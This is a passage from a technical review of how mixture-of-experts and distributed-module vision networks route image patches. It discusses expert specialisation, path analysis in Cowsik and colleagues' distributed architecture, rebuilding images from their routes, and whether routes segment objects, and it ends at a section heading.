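In the early layers, there was little relation between experts and classes. Some of these experts received patches from particular positions in the image, possibly because patches in similar positions often look alike, since corners tend to show background and the middle tends to show the object. In the last few layers, each expert mostly received patches from a handful of classes. The pattern was similar before the model was fine-tuned on ImageNet.

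The heat maps for the late layers are good evidence that patches with the same route tend to come from related images. They can't show which part of an image was sent to an expert, because each cell averages over all the patches. An expert that scores high for sharks might receive patches of the shark, the water or both. Attention has also mixed information between patches by that depth. Most images used most of the experts in every layer, so a class didn't have an expert of its own.

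Classes may also be the wrong categories to look for. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained a model on simple drawings without class labels. With five experts, one mainly received faces and cats, another received eyes and flat ovals, and a third received pencils and similar straight objects. With 23 experts, some specialised in pencils at different angles. A heat map by class would make the expert for faces and cats look less specialised than it was.

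### Experts for whole images

In *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022) put experts into a convolutional network and sent whole images to them. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and each image used two of the four experts. When the expert layer came early in the network, it grouped images largely by dominant colour. One expert's top classes were orange, rose, apple, sweet pepper and sunflower.

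When the layer came last, the groups looked more like subjects. These were the five classes with the highest average weight for each expert in one such network:

| Expert | Top classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mountain, dolphin, shark, sea, whale |
| 2 | Leopard, forest, porcupine, tiger, mushroom |
| 3 | Poppy, orange, rose, tulip, sunflower |
| 4 | Chair, cockroach, telephone, lamp, bottle |

Pavlitska and colleagues describe the recurring clusters as flowers, marine animals, trees and furniture. These names fit only loosely, since the marine-animal expert gave mountains as much weight as dolphins, and the furniture expert gave cockroaches as much as chairs. A plain background or shared colour might explain some of these groupings better than the subject.

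They also ran the network with one expert at a time, which is a form of forced routing. With a load-balancing loss, the weight an expert normally received for a class correlated at 0.87 with that expert's accuracy on the class. The experts therefore did well on different classes, and the router tended to choose the better expert for each. *Beyond Routing* (2026) also examines the experts directly, by identifying the images that produce each expert's largest outputs.

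The correlation was only 0.58 when Pavlitska and colleagues instead balanced the experts by temporarily switching off any that the router had overused. This less specialised network was slightly more accurate, at 73.1% against 71.9% for the network with the loss. An ordinary network reached 72.6%. The differences are small and each figure is an average of three runs, but in this case the more readable routes didn't come with better accuracy.

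Pavlitska and colleagues also trained experts to detect objects. Their detector examines each image at five scales, using fine feature maps for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. In one network, an expert for drawing boxes had 66% of the weight at the finest scale and almost none at the coarsest, while another had the opposite pattern. They conclude that experts specialised by object size. However, the detector already separates objects by size before routing, so the routes may reflect little more than which feature map the router received.

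These detectors had an average precision of about 33.5, compared with 35.0 for the original. Starting the experts from the original detector's weights raised this to 35.1, but the experts' specialisation became less clear.

### Does specialisation improve accuracy?

Later studies have generally found small gains in accuracy and no close link between those gains and readable routes. Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, added expert layers to vision transformers and to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They trained some models only on the standard ImageNet set and others first on a much larger version. These are the accuracies on the standard set, without and with experts:

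| Network | Standard set only | Larger set first |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 79.8% → 80.7% | 82.6% → 83.0% |
| Medium transformer | 82.8% → 82.5% | 85.2% → 85.2% |
| Smallest ConvNeXt | 82.1% → 82.1% | 82.9% → 83.5% |
| Largest ConvNeXt | 83.8% → 83.5% | 85.8% → 85.7% |

Adding experts improved some of the smaller networks but not the larger ones. The small transformer with experts used 50% more parameters on each image, so its improvement isn't due to routing alone.

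Videau and colleagues found the same change with depth as in V-MoE. Experts in the first three expert layers of a small transformer were used similarly across classes, while some in the last three were used more for animals or man-made objects. The routing maps of single images were harder to interpret, so a network can have a clear pattern in its class heat map and still give a confusing map of any one photograph. With eight experts, the transformer used seven on an average image. In a ConvNeXt, most experts processed less than a tenth of the image about half the time, and their patches were not always next to one another. The patches sent to an expert didn't follow the outline of an object or one of its parts.

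Videau and colleagues attribute the gains to the added capacity rather than to interpretable specialisation. That is plausible, but comparing networks with and without experts can't separate the two, since adding experts changes both.

In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) controlled for capacity by comparing final stages with similar numbers of parameters. They attached each one to the same type of convolutional network and trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One final stage was a single small network, and the others were divided into eight experts. Most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes. Accuracy was 87.9% with the single network and 88.2% with the experts, whether two or all eight were active per image.

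Clear specialisation thus came with a gain of only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The router in this design uses a summary of the whole image that earlier layers have already prepared for classification. Its ability to sort images by class is therefore unsurprising, and its choices contain no information about regions.

A more direct way to measure the value of routing is to keep the trained experts and randomise the router. *Do Experts Specialize?*, a student report by Poetzscher, did this with small networks that send each CIFAR-10 image to one expert. Random routing lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 83.8% with two experts, and from 86.0% to 85.6% with five. Poetzscher found that the experts often divided the images in ways that made sense to people. But the experts had learned to do much the same job, so most images could evidently go to the wrong one without harm.

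V-MoE depended more on its routers. When Riquelme and colleagues randomised one router at a time, most of the early and middle routers seemed dispensable, and randomising the second-to-last did the most damage. But when they randomised all the routers from the first expert layer up to a given depth, performance dropped quickly as that depth increased.

Most of the benefit of experts was available without any early routing. When Riquelme and colleagues trained a model with experts only in the last two possible positions, it reached a precision of 56.8%, compared with 57.7% for experts in every second block and 53.4% for none. Random early routes probably hurt the full model partly by disrupting the input to its later layers.

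Training can push specialisation to follow objects if it doesn't reliably do so already. In *Guiding the Experts*, Min, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with a soft mixture, whose experts receive blends of patches. Plots of the blending weights resembled segmentations but weren't reliably aligned with objects. The total weight on the foreground changed steadily during training, but it could rise or fall, so a bright area on such a plot could be the object or its surroundings.

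Min and colleagues used other networks to outline the labelled object in each training image, and added a penalty when the patches with above-average weight didn't match the outline. They also made the skip connection in the last expert layer adjustable. The two changes together raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet and from 75.4% to 76.8% on a subset with 100 classes. The experts also focused more consistently on the foreground, as the penalty had trained them to do.

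## Distributed neural architectures: the paths of patches through shared modules

In V-MoE, each expert belongs to one layer and the layers run in a fixed order, so a patch near the end of the network can't return to an expert from the beginning. Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) removed this restriction in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*. Their distributed neural architecture (DNA) has a shared pool of modules, and at each step a patch can go to any of them, including one it has already visited. They trained versions for images and for text, and they present the paths through the network as a new way to interpret it.

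### One forward pass

The image models take ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and cut them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches per image. In the main models, the modules are complete transformer blocks, including the attention step. A photograph goes through these stages:

1. An ordinary block processes all the patches. Cowsik and colleagues found that training worked much better if the network started without routing.
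2. A router gives each patch a gate weight for every module, using the usual matrix and softmax.
3. Each patch goes to the one or two modules with the highest weights, depending on the model.
4. Each module processes the group of patches it has received.
5. The network collects the updated patches, and the next router starts again from stage 2.
6. After eleven rounds of routing, the network averages the patch vectors and classifies the image from the average.

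Each round has its own router, but all the routers choose from the same modules. The network updates a patch's vector with this formula:

h′ = h + Σ ρᵢ · (Mᵢ(h) − h)

h is the patch's current vector, h′ is the new one, and the sum runs over the chosen modules. Mᵢ(h) is the output of module i, and ρᵢ is that module's gate weight. A transformer block already adds its input to its output, so the formula subtracts h to avoid counting it twice.

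Suppose a patch has the vector (1, 0), the one module chosen for it outputs (1, 2), and the gate weight is 0.6. The difference between output and input is (0, 2), so the new vector is (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 2) = (1, 1.2), which is 60% of the way from the input to the module's output. With a gate weight of 0.1, the vector would have moved only 10% of the way.

### Skipping a step

The model that uses two modules per step also has identity modules, which return a patch's vector unchanged. For an identity module, Mᵢ(h) − h is zero, so choosing one adds nothing to the sum and saves computation.

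To encourage skipping, Cowsik and colleagues add a bias to the identity modules' weights when the network selects modules. Suppose a patch's weights are 0.40 for module 5, 0.25 for module 9 and 0.20 for an identity module. Without a bias, the patch would go to modules 5 and 9. With a bias of 0.1, the identity module's total rises to 0.30, so it replaces module 9. The bias affects only the selection, so module 5 keeps its gate weight of 0.40.

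During training, the network adjusts the bias b at each step by a fixed amount u:

b ← b + u · sign(r · k · c̄ − c)

c is the number of patches that went to identity modules, c̄ is the average number of patches per module, k is the number of modules each patch chooses, and r sets how much skipping the designers want. If too few patches skip, the bias rises, and if too many do, it falls. Cowsik and colleagues took this method from a DeepSeek language model, which used it to balance the load between experts.

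The bias is the same for every patch at a given step, so it controls how many patches skip, while the router's weights determine which ones do. In the example, a patch with a weight of 0.35 for module 9 would still go there.

### Size and accuracy

Cowsik and colleagues compared two image models with an ordinary vision transformer:

| Network | Modules to choose from | Routers | Parameters in total | Parameters active per patch | ImageNet accuracy |
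|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (12 blocks) | None | None | 22 million | 22 million | 79.8% |
| DNA, one module per step | 18 | 11 | 34 million | 22 million | 79.1% |
| DNA, two modules per step, with skipping | 24 | 11 | 18 million | 18 million | 78.8% |

In the one-module model, a patch passes through twelve blocks, as in the ordinary transformer: the opening block and eleven routed ones. The DNA has about 50% more parameters than the transformer but is 0.7 percentage points less accurate, so free choice of modules brought no gain in accuracy at this size. The current implementation also runs more slowly. Cowsik and colleagues wanted to show that such networks can work and to study the structure they develop, rather than to set records.

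For that reason, they also left out the load-balancing loss, so nothing forced the routers to send similar patches to different modules. Some modules processed many more patches than others, but few were completely unused.

Unlike V-MoE's experts, the DNA modules accept any number of patches, so an image's routes should not depend on the other images in the batch.

### Paths

Cowsik and colleagues write a path as a list of module numbers. With four steps, three patches in a photograph of a bird might have these paths:

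- Sky on the left: [3, 7, 7, 12]
- Sky on the right: [3, 7, 7, 12]
- Beak: [3, 7, 2, 12]

The two sky patches share a path and use module 7 twice in a row. The beak patch's path differs from theirs only at the third step. Order matters, so [7, 3, 2, 12] would be a different path from the beak patch's even though it contains the same modules.

When each patch uses two modules per step, Cowsik and colleagues record a list of module pairs, which they call a ribbon. Over eleven steps, one ribbon contains 2¹¹ = 2,048 single paths. Like routing maps, paths and ribbons leave out the gate weights.

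With 18 modules and eleven steps, there are 18¹¹ possible paths, or about 64 trillion. The 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set contain only 9.8 million patches, so most of these paths cannot occur there.

The number of paths also makes the routing look more varied than it is. In the one-module model, almost all patches follow the same route for the first five steps, so only about six of the eleven choices depend much on the input. Six choices among 18 modules allow 34 million combinations, or at most 25 bits of information per patch, compared with 46 bits if all eleven choices were free.

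The one-module model therefore behaves much like an ordinary transformer for its first half, and sends patches along different paths later. The two-module model's early choices respond to low-level features of the image, but its routing, too, is more varied near the output. This fits evidence from V-MoE that randomising one early router usually did little harm to performance.

### Which patches exchange information

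Unlike in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, routing in a DNA restricts attention, because the attention step is inside the modules and each module computes attention only between the patches it has received. A patch's route therefore determines both which function the network applies to it and which other patches it can receive information from.

In the bird example, the beak and sky patches can exchange information at steps one and two because they are in the same modules. They can't at step three, where the beak patch is in module 2 and the sky patch is in module 7. A patch that skips a step takes no part in attention at that step, whereas a patch that V-MoE's experts skip still does.

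Splitting the patches also saves computation. Attention between 196 patches involves 196² = 38,416 pairs, counting each direction and each patch's attention to itself. Two separate groups of 98 involve only 19,208 pairs in total. *DTRNet* (2025) uses a simpler version of this idea. Its router sends each token either through attention or past it, and only tokens sent through attention exchange information.

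Patches with different paths can still exchange information, however. In the one-module model, nearly all the patches go through the opening block and the first five routed steps together, so they exchange information before their paths separate. Paths can also differ at only one step, as in the example, and the patches then share a module at all the others.

Cowsik and colleagues colour each patch on a routing map by how common its path is, and explain that patches of different colours don't attend to each other in the later steps. But two unrelated paths that are about equally common would have similar colours, and two paths that differ only at the last step could have very different ones. The map therefore can't show exactly which patches exchanged information, although the full list of paths could.

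They also trained two versions in which attention and the multilayer networks are separate modules, so a patch's path shows when it took part in attention. Both used more attention modules in the early steps and more multilayer networks near the output. Accuracy was 76.4% with one module per step and 78.9% with two.

### What patches on the same path have in common

To find out what the paths respond to, Cowsik and colleagues recorded the path of every patch in the validation images, using the one-module model. They ranked the paths from most to least common, picked four, and displayed 60 randomly chosen patches from each:

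| Rank of the path | What the patches show |
|---|---|
| 5 | Edges |
| 15 | Flat areas of colour |
| 775 | Brass instruments |
| 941 | Puzzle pieces |

Patches on the common paths came from many different kinds of images, while patches on the rarer paths came from images that looked alike. The gallery is reasonable evidence that patches with the same path can share content. Cowsik and colleagues also chose the 60 patches at random, so they could not show only those that fitted the description.

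They chose the four paths as representative examples but don't report how many other paths have such a clear theme. They also don't say how many photographs the 60 puzzle patches came from, and a single photograph of a jigsaw could supply dozens. The network may have grouped the brass instrument patches by the distinctive colour and shine of polished brass, without recognising an instrument.

The text version shows that common content can also take rare paths. Its most common path collected forms of the verb "to be", such as "is" and "were", and another common one collected full stops. But the word "this" dominated the 65,536th most common path. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that common words on rare paths carry information about their context. If the same happens in images, two similar patches of grass might take different paths because of what surrounds them, and a gallery of single patches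 would not show why.

### The same analysis without training

Cowsik and colleagues also examined the paths in an untrained network with random weights. Most of the earlier studies of routing lacked this control.

In both the trained and untrained image networks, path frequencies follow a power law, meaning that frequency falls as a fixed power of rank. In the untrained network the exponent is −1, so the tenth most common path has about ten times as many patches as the hundredth. The text models also follow a power law, with an exponent of −1 before training and −1.2 after.

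The power law, with its few very common paths and long tail of rare ones, doesn't show that the network has specialised or learned anything at all. Choosing modules purely at random would make all paths about equally common, but even an untrained router tends to send similar patches the same way, and photographs contain many patches that look alike.

The untrained network also groups patches by appearance. In its galleries, patches with the same route look even more alike than those in the trained network's, and some are nearly identical. Cowsik and colleagues attribute this to their choice of initial weights, which keeps similar inputs similar through the layers. A gallery of similar-looking patches is therefore not evidence of training on its own either.

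Training does seem to have changed which patches the network groups together. The rank-5 path collects edges from very different images, whereas the untrained network's groups consist of near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues found that routers in language models gave similar scores to similar tokens but sometimes also to tokens with different vectors, which helps to explain the difference. A trained router can therefore group patches that look different, and these cases are more interesting because visual similarity doesn't explain them.

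However, the two galleries are not a fair comparison, because the trained examples come from a model that uses one module per step and the untrained ones come from a model that uses two. Choosing two modules from 24 gives 276 possible outcomes, compared with 18 for the one-module model. Sharing a ribbon in the two-module model therefore requires a much more specific match, so patches that do should look more alike even if training made no difference. The untrained examples also have different ranks (1, 5, 10,004 and 10,006).

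A better control would compare paths of the same rank in the one-module model before and after training. The test could be how often patches on the same path show the same kind of object, compared with groups of patches matched for colour and texture. If the trained paths still grouped the objects better, appearance alone would not explain the grouping.

Random networks can also look interpretable in areas other than routing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. In many settings, features from random and trained language models had similar automatic interpretability scores. They recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network.

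### Paths in language models

*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) examined paths in ordinary language models, whose layers run in a fixed order. Some paths mainly processed punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said". Each recorded path includes only the top expert in each layer, although the main model used four per token.

A model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer has about 10²⁹ possible paths. Gu and colleagues stress that tokens use only a small fraction of them, as would be true in any practical sample; theirs had about 7 million tokens. The paths had an entropy of 22.2 bits, close to the 22.7 bits expected if every token took a different path. Most paths in the sample were therefore probably very rare, although some common ones had a clear theme.

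The common paths appeared early in training. Gu and colleagues paused one model after 1.25% of its training, identified its most common paths, and allowed only those for the rest of the training. This model's neighbouring layers shared routers, which made its paths more concentrated. With 500 paths, it averaged 48.9% on a set of language tests, about the same as with unrestricted routing (48.7%). It averaged 48.2% with 100 paths and 46.2% with ten.

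A few hundred paths were evidently enough for these tests. But the experts could adapt to the restriction during the remaining training, so the experiment doesn't show that those particular paths were needed.

Gu and colleagues also trained a model whose routers kept their random initial weights. It averaged 45.1%, compared with 47.5% for the model with learned routers, and was clearly worse at predicting text. This suggests that the learned groups are more useful than those formed by random routers. Cowsik and colleagues report no comparison like this for images. Training a DNA with frozen random routers would show how much of its accuracy depends on learning where to send each patch.

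### Computation per image

Because patches can skip steps in the two-module model, Cowsik and colleagues could measure how much computation each image receives. They counted the modules each patch used, excluding identity modules, then averaged this count over the image and divided it by the maximum, so that an image whose patches never skip scores 1. With two modules at each of eleven steps, the maximum is 22. A patch that chose an identity module five times would use 17 and score 17/22 = 0.77.

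The scores had a roughly bell-shaped distribution across the validation images. Cowsik and colleagues displayed four random images from the top 1%, four from the middle and four from the bottom 1%. The images that used the most computation were full of textures and intricate boundaries, while those that used the least were visually simple and had no clear object. Within images, patches with textures and boundaries also used more computation than flat areas.

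This agrees with Figurnov and colleagues' network, whose early computation maps also followed low-level features. Cowsik and colleagues also compare their result with V-MoE's dropped patches, but Riquelme and colleagues described the patches V-MoE kept as relevant objects rather than boundaries.

A patch that receives more computation doesn't necessarily matter more for the classification. Textured gravel behind a dog might receive more than the dog's smooth coat. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the extra computation goes toward segmenting the image into objects, but a router that responded only to contrast could produce the same examples. One could distinguish these explanations by comparing the computation for a patch on an object's outline with that for a patch on an equally sharp edge within the background.

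The untrained network would be a useful control here too. An untrained router might also send flat patches to identity modules more or less often than textured ones, because flat patches have similar vectors and tend to be routed together. Cowsik and colleagues compared the trained and untrained networks only for the paths.

### Module reuse

A patch reuses a module if it visits the module more than once, as the sky patches did with module 7. On average, the image models reused 25% of their parameters with one module per step and 15% with two. Nothing in the training rewarded reuse. In the one-module model, reuse reduces the number of distinct parameters in use from 22 million to about 17 million.

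Images with a lot of reuse tended to be complex scenes in which no single object stood out. For these images, the network mostly reused modules that received all the patches, so information could spread across the whole image. Images with little reuse were harder to describe, though Cowsik and colleagues suspect that a large object filled most of the frame. They also checked the images that used the fewest distinct parameters and found that the network classified them correctly and with high confidence, so heavy reuse isn't a sign that the network failed.

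Cowsik and colleagues then compared reuse in the two image models, which they had trained separately, and found that the models tended to reuse modules on the same images. They call the correlation high but give no coefficient in the text. The correlation is some of their best evidence that routing reflects the images, because the module numbers in one network have no connection to those in the other, and an accident in the training of one model would be unlikely to appear in both.

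The text models make this evidence somewhat stronger. Two of them showed no correlation in reuse across documents, and Cowsik and colleagues conclude that reuse in text is probably random. The design therefore does not automatically produce agreement like that between the image models. Their agreement could still come from a simple property of the photographs, such as the amount of texture, and two untrained image networks might also agree.

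Reuse and skipping seem to depend on different properties of an image. In the two-module image model, the amount of reuse did not correlate with the number of skipped modules, so a single score for how difficult an image is would not explain both.

### Changing a path

All this evidence is correlational, and Cowsik and colleagues don't report overriding a path to see whether the classification changes. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes such a test in a later design, in which a router also picks each next layer from a shared collection. On sudoku puzzles and mazes, the model learned different layer orders for different solution strategies. When the researchers forced it to use the path for one strategy, it followed that strategy.

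The same test would be harder to interpret in an image DNA. Moving a beak patch from module 2 to module 7 would change the function the network applies to it. It would also move the patch to another attention group, which changes the information available to every patch in both groups. If the classification then changed, the cause could be module 7's weights or the change in attention groups. One way to separate these causes would be to apply module 7's weights to the beak patch while keeping it in its original attention group and leaving all other patches' routes and groups unchanged.

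## Rebuilding images from their routes: do the paths segment objects?

Cowsik and colleagues also recorded the paths that each photograph's patches took through a trained network, then searched for a new image whose patches would take the same paths. The new images resembled the photographs. Based on this and a related experiment on groups of patches, they suggest that the routing decisions largely have to do with segmenting objects.

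### Working backwards from the paths

The search has five stages:

1. The network processes a photograph, and a log records which modules each patch goes to at each step.
2. Random noise replaces the photograph.
3. The routers compute gate weights for the noise. The procedure adds up the weights of the modules in the log, even where other modules have higher weights.
4. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect this total, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.
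5. It repeats stages 3 and 4 for 2,048 updates. The network's own parameters stay the same throughout.

The total is:

O = Σₛ Σₜ Σᵢ ρᵢ(s, t)

s runs over the routing steps up to a chosen limit, t runs over the patches, and i runs over the modules in the log for that patch and step. ρᵢ(s, t) is the gate weight of module i. With eleven steps and 196 patches there are 2,156 routing decisions. Each adds at most 1, so the total can't exceed 2,156.

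The search maximises a sum of probabilities, which isn't quite the same as the goal Cowsik and colleagues describe, maximising the probability that each patch follows its original path. For a patch that makes two decisions, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but if the decisions are independent, the probability of making both is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The search can therefore make some of the original decisions less likely in order to make others more likely, and Cowsik and colleagues don't report how many of the original decisions the finished images reproduce.

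They explain the search with Bayes' theorem. If ρᵢ is the probability of choice i given an image x, then:

log P(i | x) = log P(x | i) + log P(i) − log P(x)

P(i) doesn't depend on the image, so the search favours images that are common among those routed to module i but rare in general. The last term lets a bizarre image that would never occur in practice score well because its P(x) is very low, and nothing in the formula keeps the result looking like a photograph.

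Keeping the rebuilt image recognisable requires restrictions on it, called regularizers. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes a search without them for an image that strongly activated a network's "bell pepper" output. The search produced fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would have recognised as one.

Cowsik and colleagues took some of their regularizers from *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) and others from earlier work on visualising networks. They build the image out of waves, giving coarse waves more weight than fine ones, and adjust the colours towards combinations that are common in photographs. Before each update they randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly, change its colours and add noise, so only patterns that survive these changes can develop.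 They also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels.

The regularizers therefore account for much of the smoothness and the broad shapes of the rebuilt images. But they are the same for every photograph, so the routes must be why one search produces a bird and another produces a dog.

### Edges, then light and dark, then an object

Cowsik and colleagues ran the search with different limits on the number of routing steps, labeled 0 to 10. In the model with two modules per step, the decisions in steps 1 to 3 produced edges and textures. Adding steps 4 to 6 produced areas of light and dark. The object suddenly appeared at step 7, and the remaining steps refined details such as the arrangement of an animal's parts. The one-module model produced little before the sixth router, because its early choices hardly depend on the image, but the object also appeared suddenly at step 7.

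They interpret the transition as the point where the network starts to collect information from the earlier steps and classify the image. However, the sequence isn't specific to routing. Ghiasi and colleagues found that features in ordinary vision transformers also progress from edges and textures to parts and then to whole objects. A router only multiplies a patch's vector by a matrix, so its choices can reflect whatever the preceding blocks have put into that vector. The sequence may therefore come entirely from what the blocks compute at each depth, and not from routing.

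Cowsik and colleagues show three selected photographs rebuilt from all the steps and report how the network classified the results:

| Photograph | Top label for the rebuilt image | Probability | Rest of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell peppers | Spotlight | 48% | Matchstick, candle, car mirror, snowmobile |
| Hummingbird | Hummingbird | 55% | All birds |
| Welsh springer spaniel | Papillon, another breed of dog | 44% | All dogs |

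The rebuilt images kept some of the layout, including the three peppers and the grass behind the bird. The colours changed, with yellow peppers turning pink and a black dog turning white.

This is good evidence that the routes carry information about the image, and they could plausibly hold enough for a recognisable picture. In the two-module model, each decision picks one of 276 pairs of modules, which carries at most 8.1 bits. All 2,156 decisions together could hold up to about 17,500 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes. The photograph takes up about 150 kilobytes uncompressed, but a recognisable thumbnail can fit into two kilobytes. Nuriyev and Kulp had to train a separate decoder to recover text from routes, whereas this search uses the routed network itself. Some of the detail could still come from the network's weights, because the network was trained on many photographs of birds and dogs.

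The peppers raise a problem for explaining the network's answers by its paths. If the rebuilt image takes the original image's paths, the same paths can lead to "bell pepper" for one image and "spotlight" for another, so the paths alone don't determine the answer. If it doesn't, the search has partly failed, and the rebuilt image is weaker evidence of what the paths contain. Counting how many of the two images' module choices match would show which happened.

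Readers also see each rebuilt image next to its original, which makes the resemblance easier to find. A fairer test would show people only the rebuilt image and ask them to pick the original from several photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports a similar test for ordinary convolutional networks. Participants saw either optimised images or real photographs that strongly activated part of a network, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They did well above chance with the optimised images and even better with the photographs. Real photographs with similar routes might therefore show what a path responds to more clearly than rebuilt images do.

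### The lost colours

Cowsik and colleagues take the changed colours as a sign that the network makes its choices on the basis of "specifically semantic boundaries". One of their regularizers offers a simpler explanation. Before each update it changes every colour channel c of the image as follows:

c′ = e^σ · c + ε

σ and ε are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for red, green and blue. The channel values lie between 0 and 1, so a typical shift is as large as the whole range from dark to bright. An image that gets new colours at every update gives the search little reason to settle on the original ones. The network also saw randomly recoloured photographs during its training, which would have made it less sensitive to colour in the first place.

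Other results suggest that the routes do respond to colour. One of the most common paths collected flat areas of colour, and in the experiment on groups of patches, the search recovered a dog's white colour.

Optimised images can also mislead about how a network processes natural ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared how ordinary networks process the two kinds of image. If an optimised image of a cat explained how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat, but the two kinds of image mostly activated different units. The researchers also made a network's optimised images show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, by adding a small circuit that barely changed its accuracy on real photographs (from 69.1% to 68.7%).

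The search in a DNA pushes the module choices to match those for the photograph, so it partly avoids this problem. But two images can go through the same modules with very different vectors. Comparing the vectors inside each module for the original and the rebuilt image would be a useful check.

### Rebuilding from a group of patches

The experiment behind the segmentation hypothesis uses only some of the patches. Cowsik and colleagues put all the patches of a photograph that share a complete path into one group. In their examples, one group follows the outline of a hummingbird, and others cover parts of a shirt or the sky. They then ran the same search, but counted only the decisions of one group:

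O = Σₛ Σₜ∈T Σᵢ ρᵢ(s, t)

T is the chosen group, and s now always runs up to step 10. The search can still change pixels anywhere in the image, and does so if they affect the group's routes.

They tried this first with the whole image starting as noise. The search recovered some general features of the original, such as a dog's white coat, the texture of cloth or a cloudy sky, but little detail. They then kept the original pixels inside the group and let the search fill in the rest, which gave much more detailed results. For example, the search filled in the hummingbird's interior from its outline and continued the shirt's colour from part of the shirt.

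Cowsik and colleagues write that the search reproduced only the object the group belonged to, so the shirt's patches reproduced the shirt but not the dog below it. They infer that the routing decisions depend mainly on each object separately, and so they "hypothesize that decisions are largely related to object segmentation". The paper's conclusion presents this hypothesis as a finding that the model "essentially learns to segment the image".

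Their captions describe the same experiment a little differently. According to them, the boundary patches hold information about both the object and the background, and the search generates the object "and some background". If so, the hummingbird's outline is a poor example of routes that depend on one object at a time.

The second version also lacks a control. The preserved pixels show the edge of a bird, probably with bits of feather and beak, and a network trained on birds might fill in the rest almost regardless of which modules were targeted. A control could keep the same pixels but maximise the weights of randomly chosen modules, or of the modules that a different photograph's patches went to. If the interior of the bird still appeared, the preserved pixels rather than the routes would explain the result.

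### Boundaries and objects

Even if a path does group boundary patches together, that is an odd kind of segmentation. Segmentation puts all the patches of a bird into one region and the sky into another, whereas a path that collects the bird's outline separates that outline from the rest of the bird.

Suppose a bird covers 40 patches, 16 on its edge and 24 inside. The usual overlap score divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. If all the interior patches share a path, their group scores 24/40 = 0.6 against the outline a person would draw. The edge patches score at most 16/40 = 0.4. To recover the whole bird, someone would have to know that the two paths belong together, and the routing map doesn't contain that information. A router that responded only to strong edges could group the edge patches without distinguishing one object from another.

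Cowsik and colleagues give no overlap scores against human-drawn outlines, and their examples come from a handful of photographs. Research on ordinary transformers gives mixed evidence on whether the DNA would score well. Caron, Touvron and colleagues found that transformers trained without labels contain explicit information about segmentation, but that this information is less clear in transformers trained on labels, as the DNA was (*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, 2021). *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) reports overlap scores of only 14.1 and 19.2 out of 100 for the attention maps of two ordinary transformers trained on labels.

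However, attention maps may understate the information a network contains. According to *Teaching Matters* (2022), transformers separate foreground from background quite well by their middle layers, and the maps of label-trained networks become much worse only in later layers. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes a change in training that makes label-trained transformers separate foreground from background and even distinguish the parts of objects.

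Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested the patch vectors directly. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from two patches' vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The probe was right for 84.2% of pairs with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and for 90.2% with the best network trained without labels.

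A DNA's routers probably receive similar information, so the segmentation hypothesis is plausible, but a router may not be able to use much of it. Li and colleagues' best probe compared the two patches' vectors directly. Another probe, which used a matrix and a softmax to assign each patch to an object and then compared the assignments, did worse. They explain that sorting patches into separate categories discards information. A router has the same form as this weaker probe, and it wasn't trained to identify objects.

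### How much a patch's vector depends on other patches

By the later steps, attention has mixed information between patches, so a position's colour on a routing map may partly reflect other parts of the image. Huang and Chang (2025) found such mixing in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, where they trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. They took an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed, so that the remaining object looked exactly the same in both. Then they copied the vector at that object's patch from the middle layers of the two-object run into the one-object run. The network's answer changed from one to two, evidently because the vector also carried information about the removed object.

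In the hummingbird experiment, the search could raise the weights for the boundary patches by drawing the inside of the bird, so the routes of those patches must depend on pixels outside their own squares. This also supports the idea that routes depend on the whole object, but it means that the route of any one patch is weak evidence about the pixels at its own position.

This mixing is limited, though. Ghiasi and colleagues were surprised by how local the patch vectors remained in an ordinary transformer. In the fifth layer, one feature responded to almost all the patches of a gravel road but not to the lizard sitting on it. Only the last layer spread information evenly. After that layer, the classification layer could classify the image correctly from a single patch's vector 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% in normal use. In a DNA, the last router chooses before the last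 module runs, so mixing in that module can't affect any route.

Some patches' routes may not reflect what the patches show. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large transformers use certain redundant patches to store information about the whole image and discard what those patches show. On a routing map, such a patch in an empty stretch of sky could get its colour from the bird elsewhere in the image. It's unclear whether this happens in networks as small as the DNA models.

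### Information that the network doesn't use

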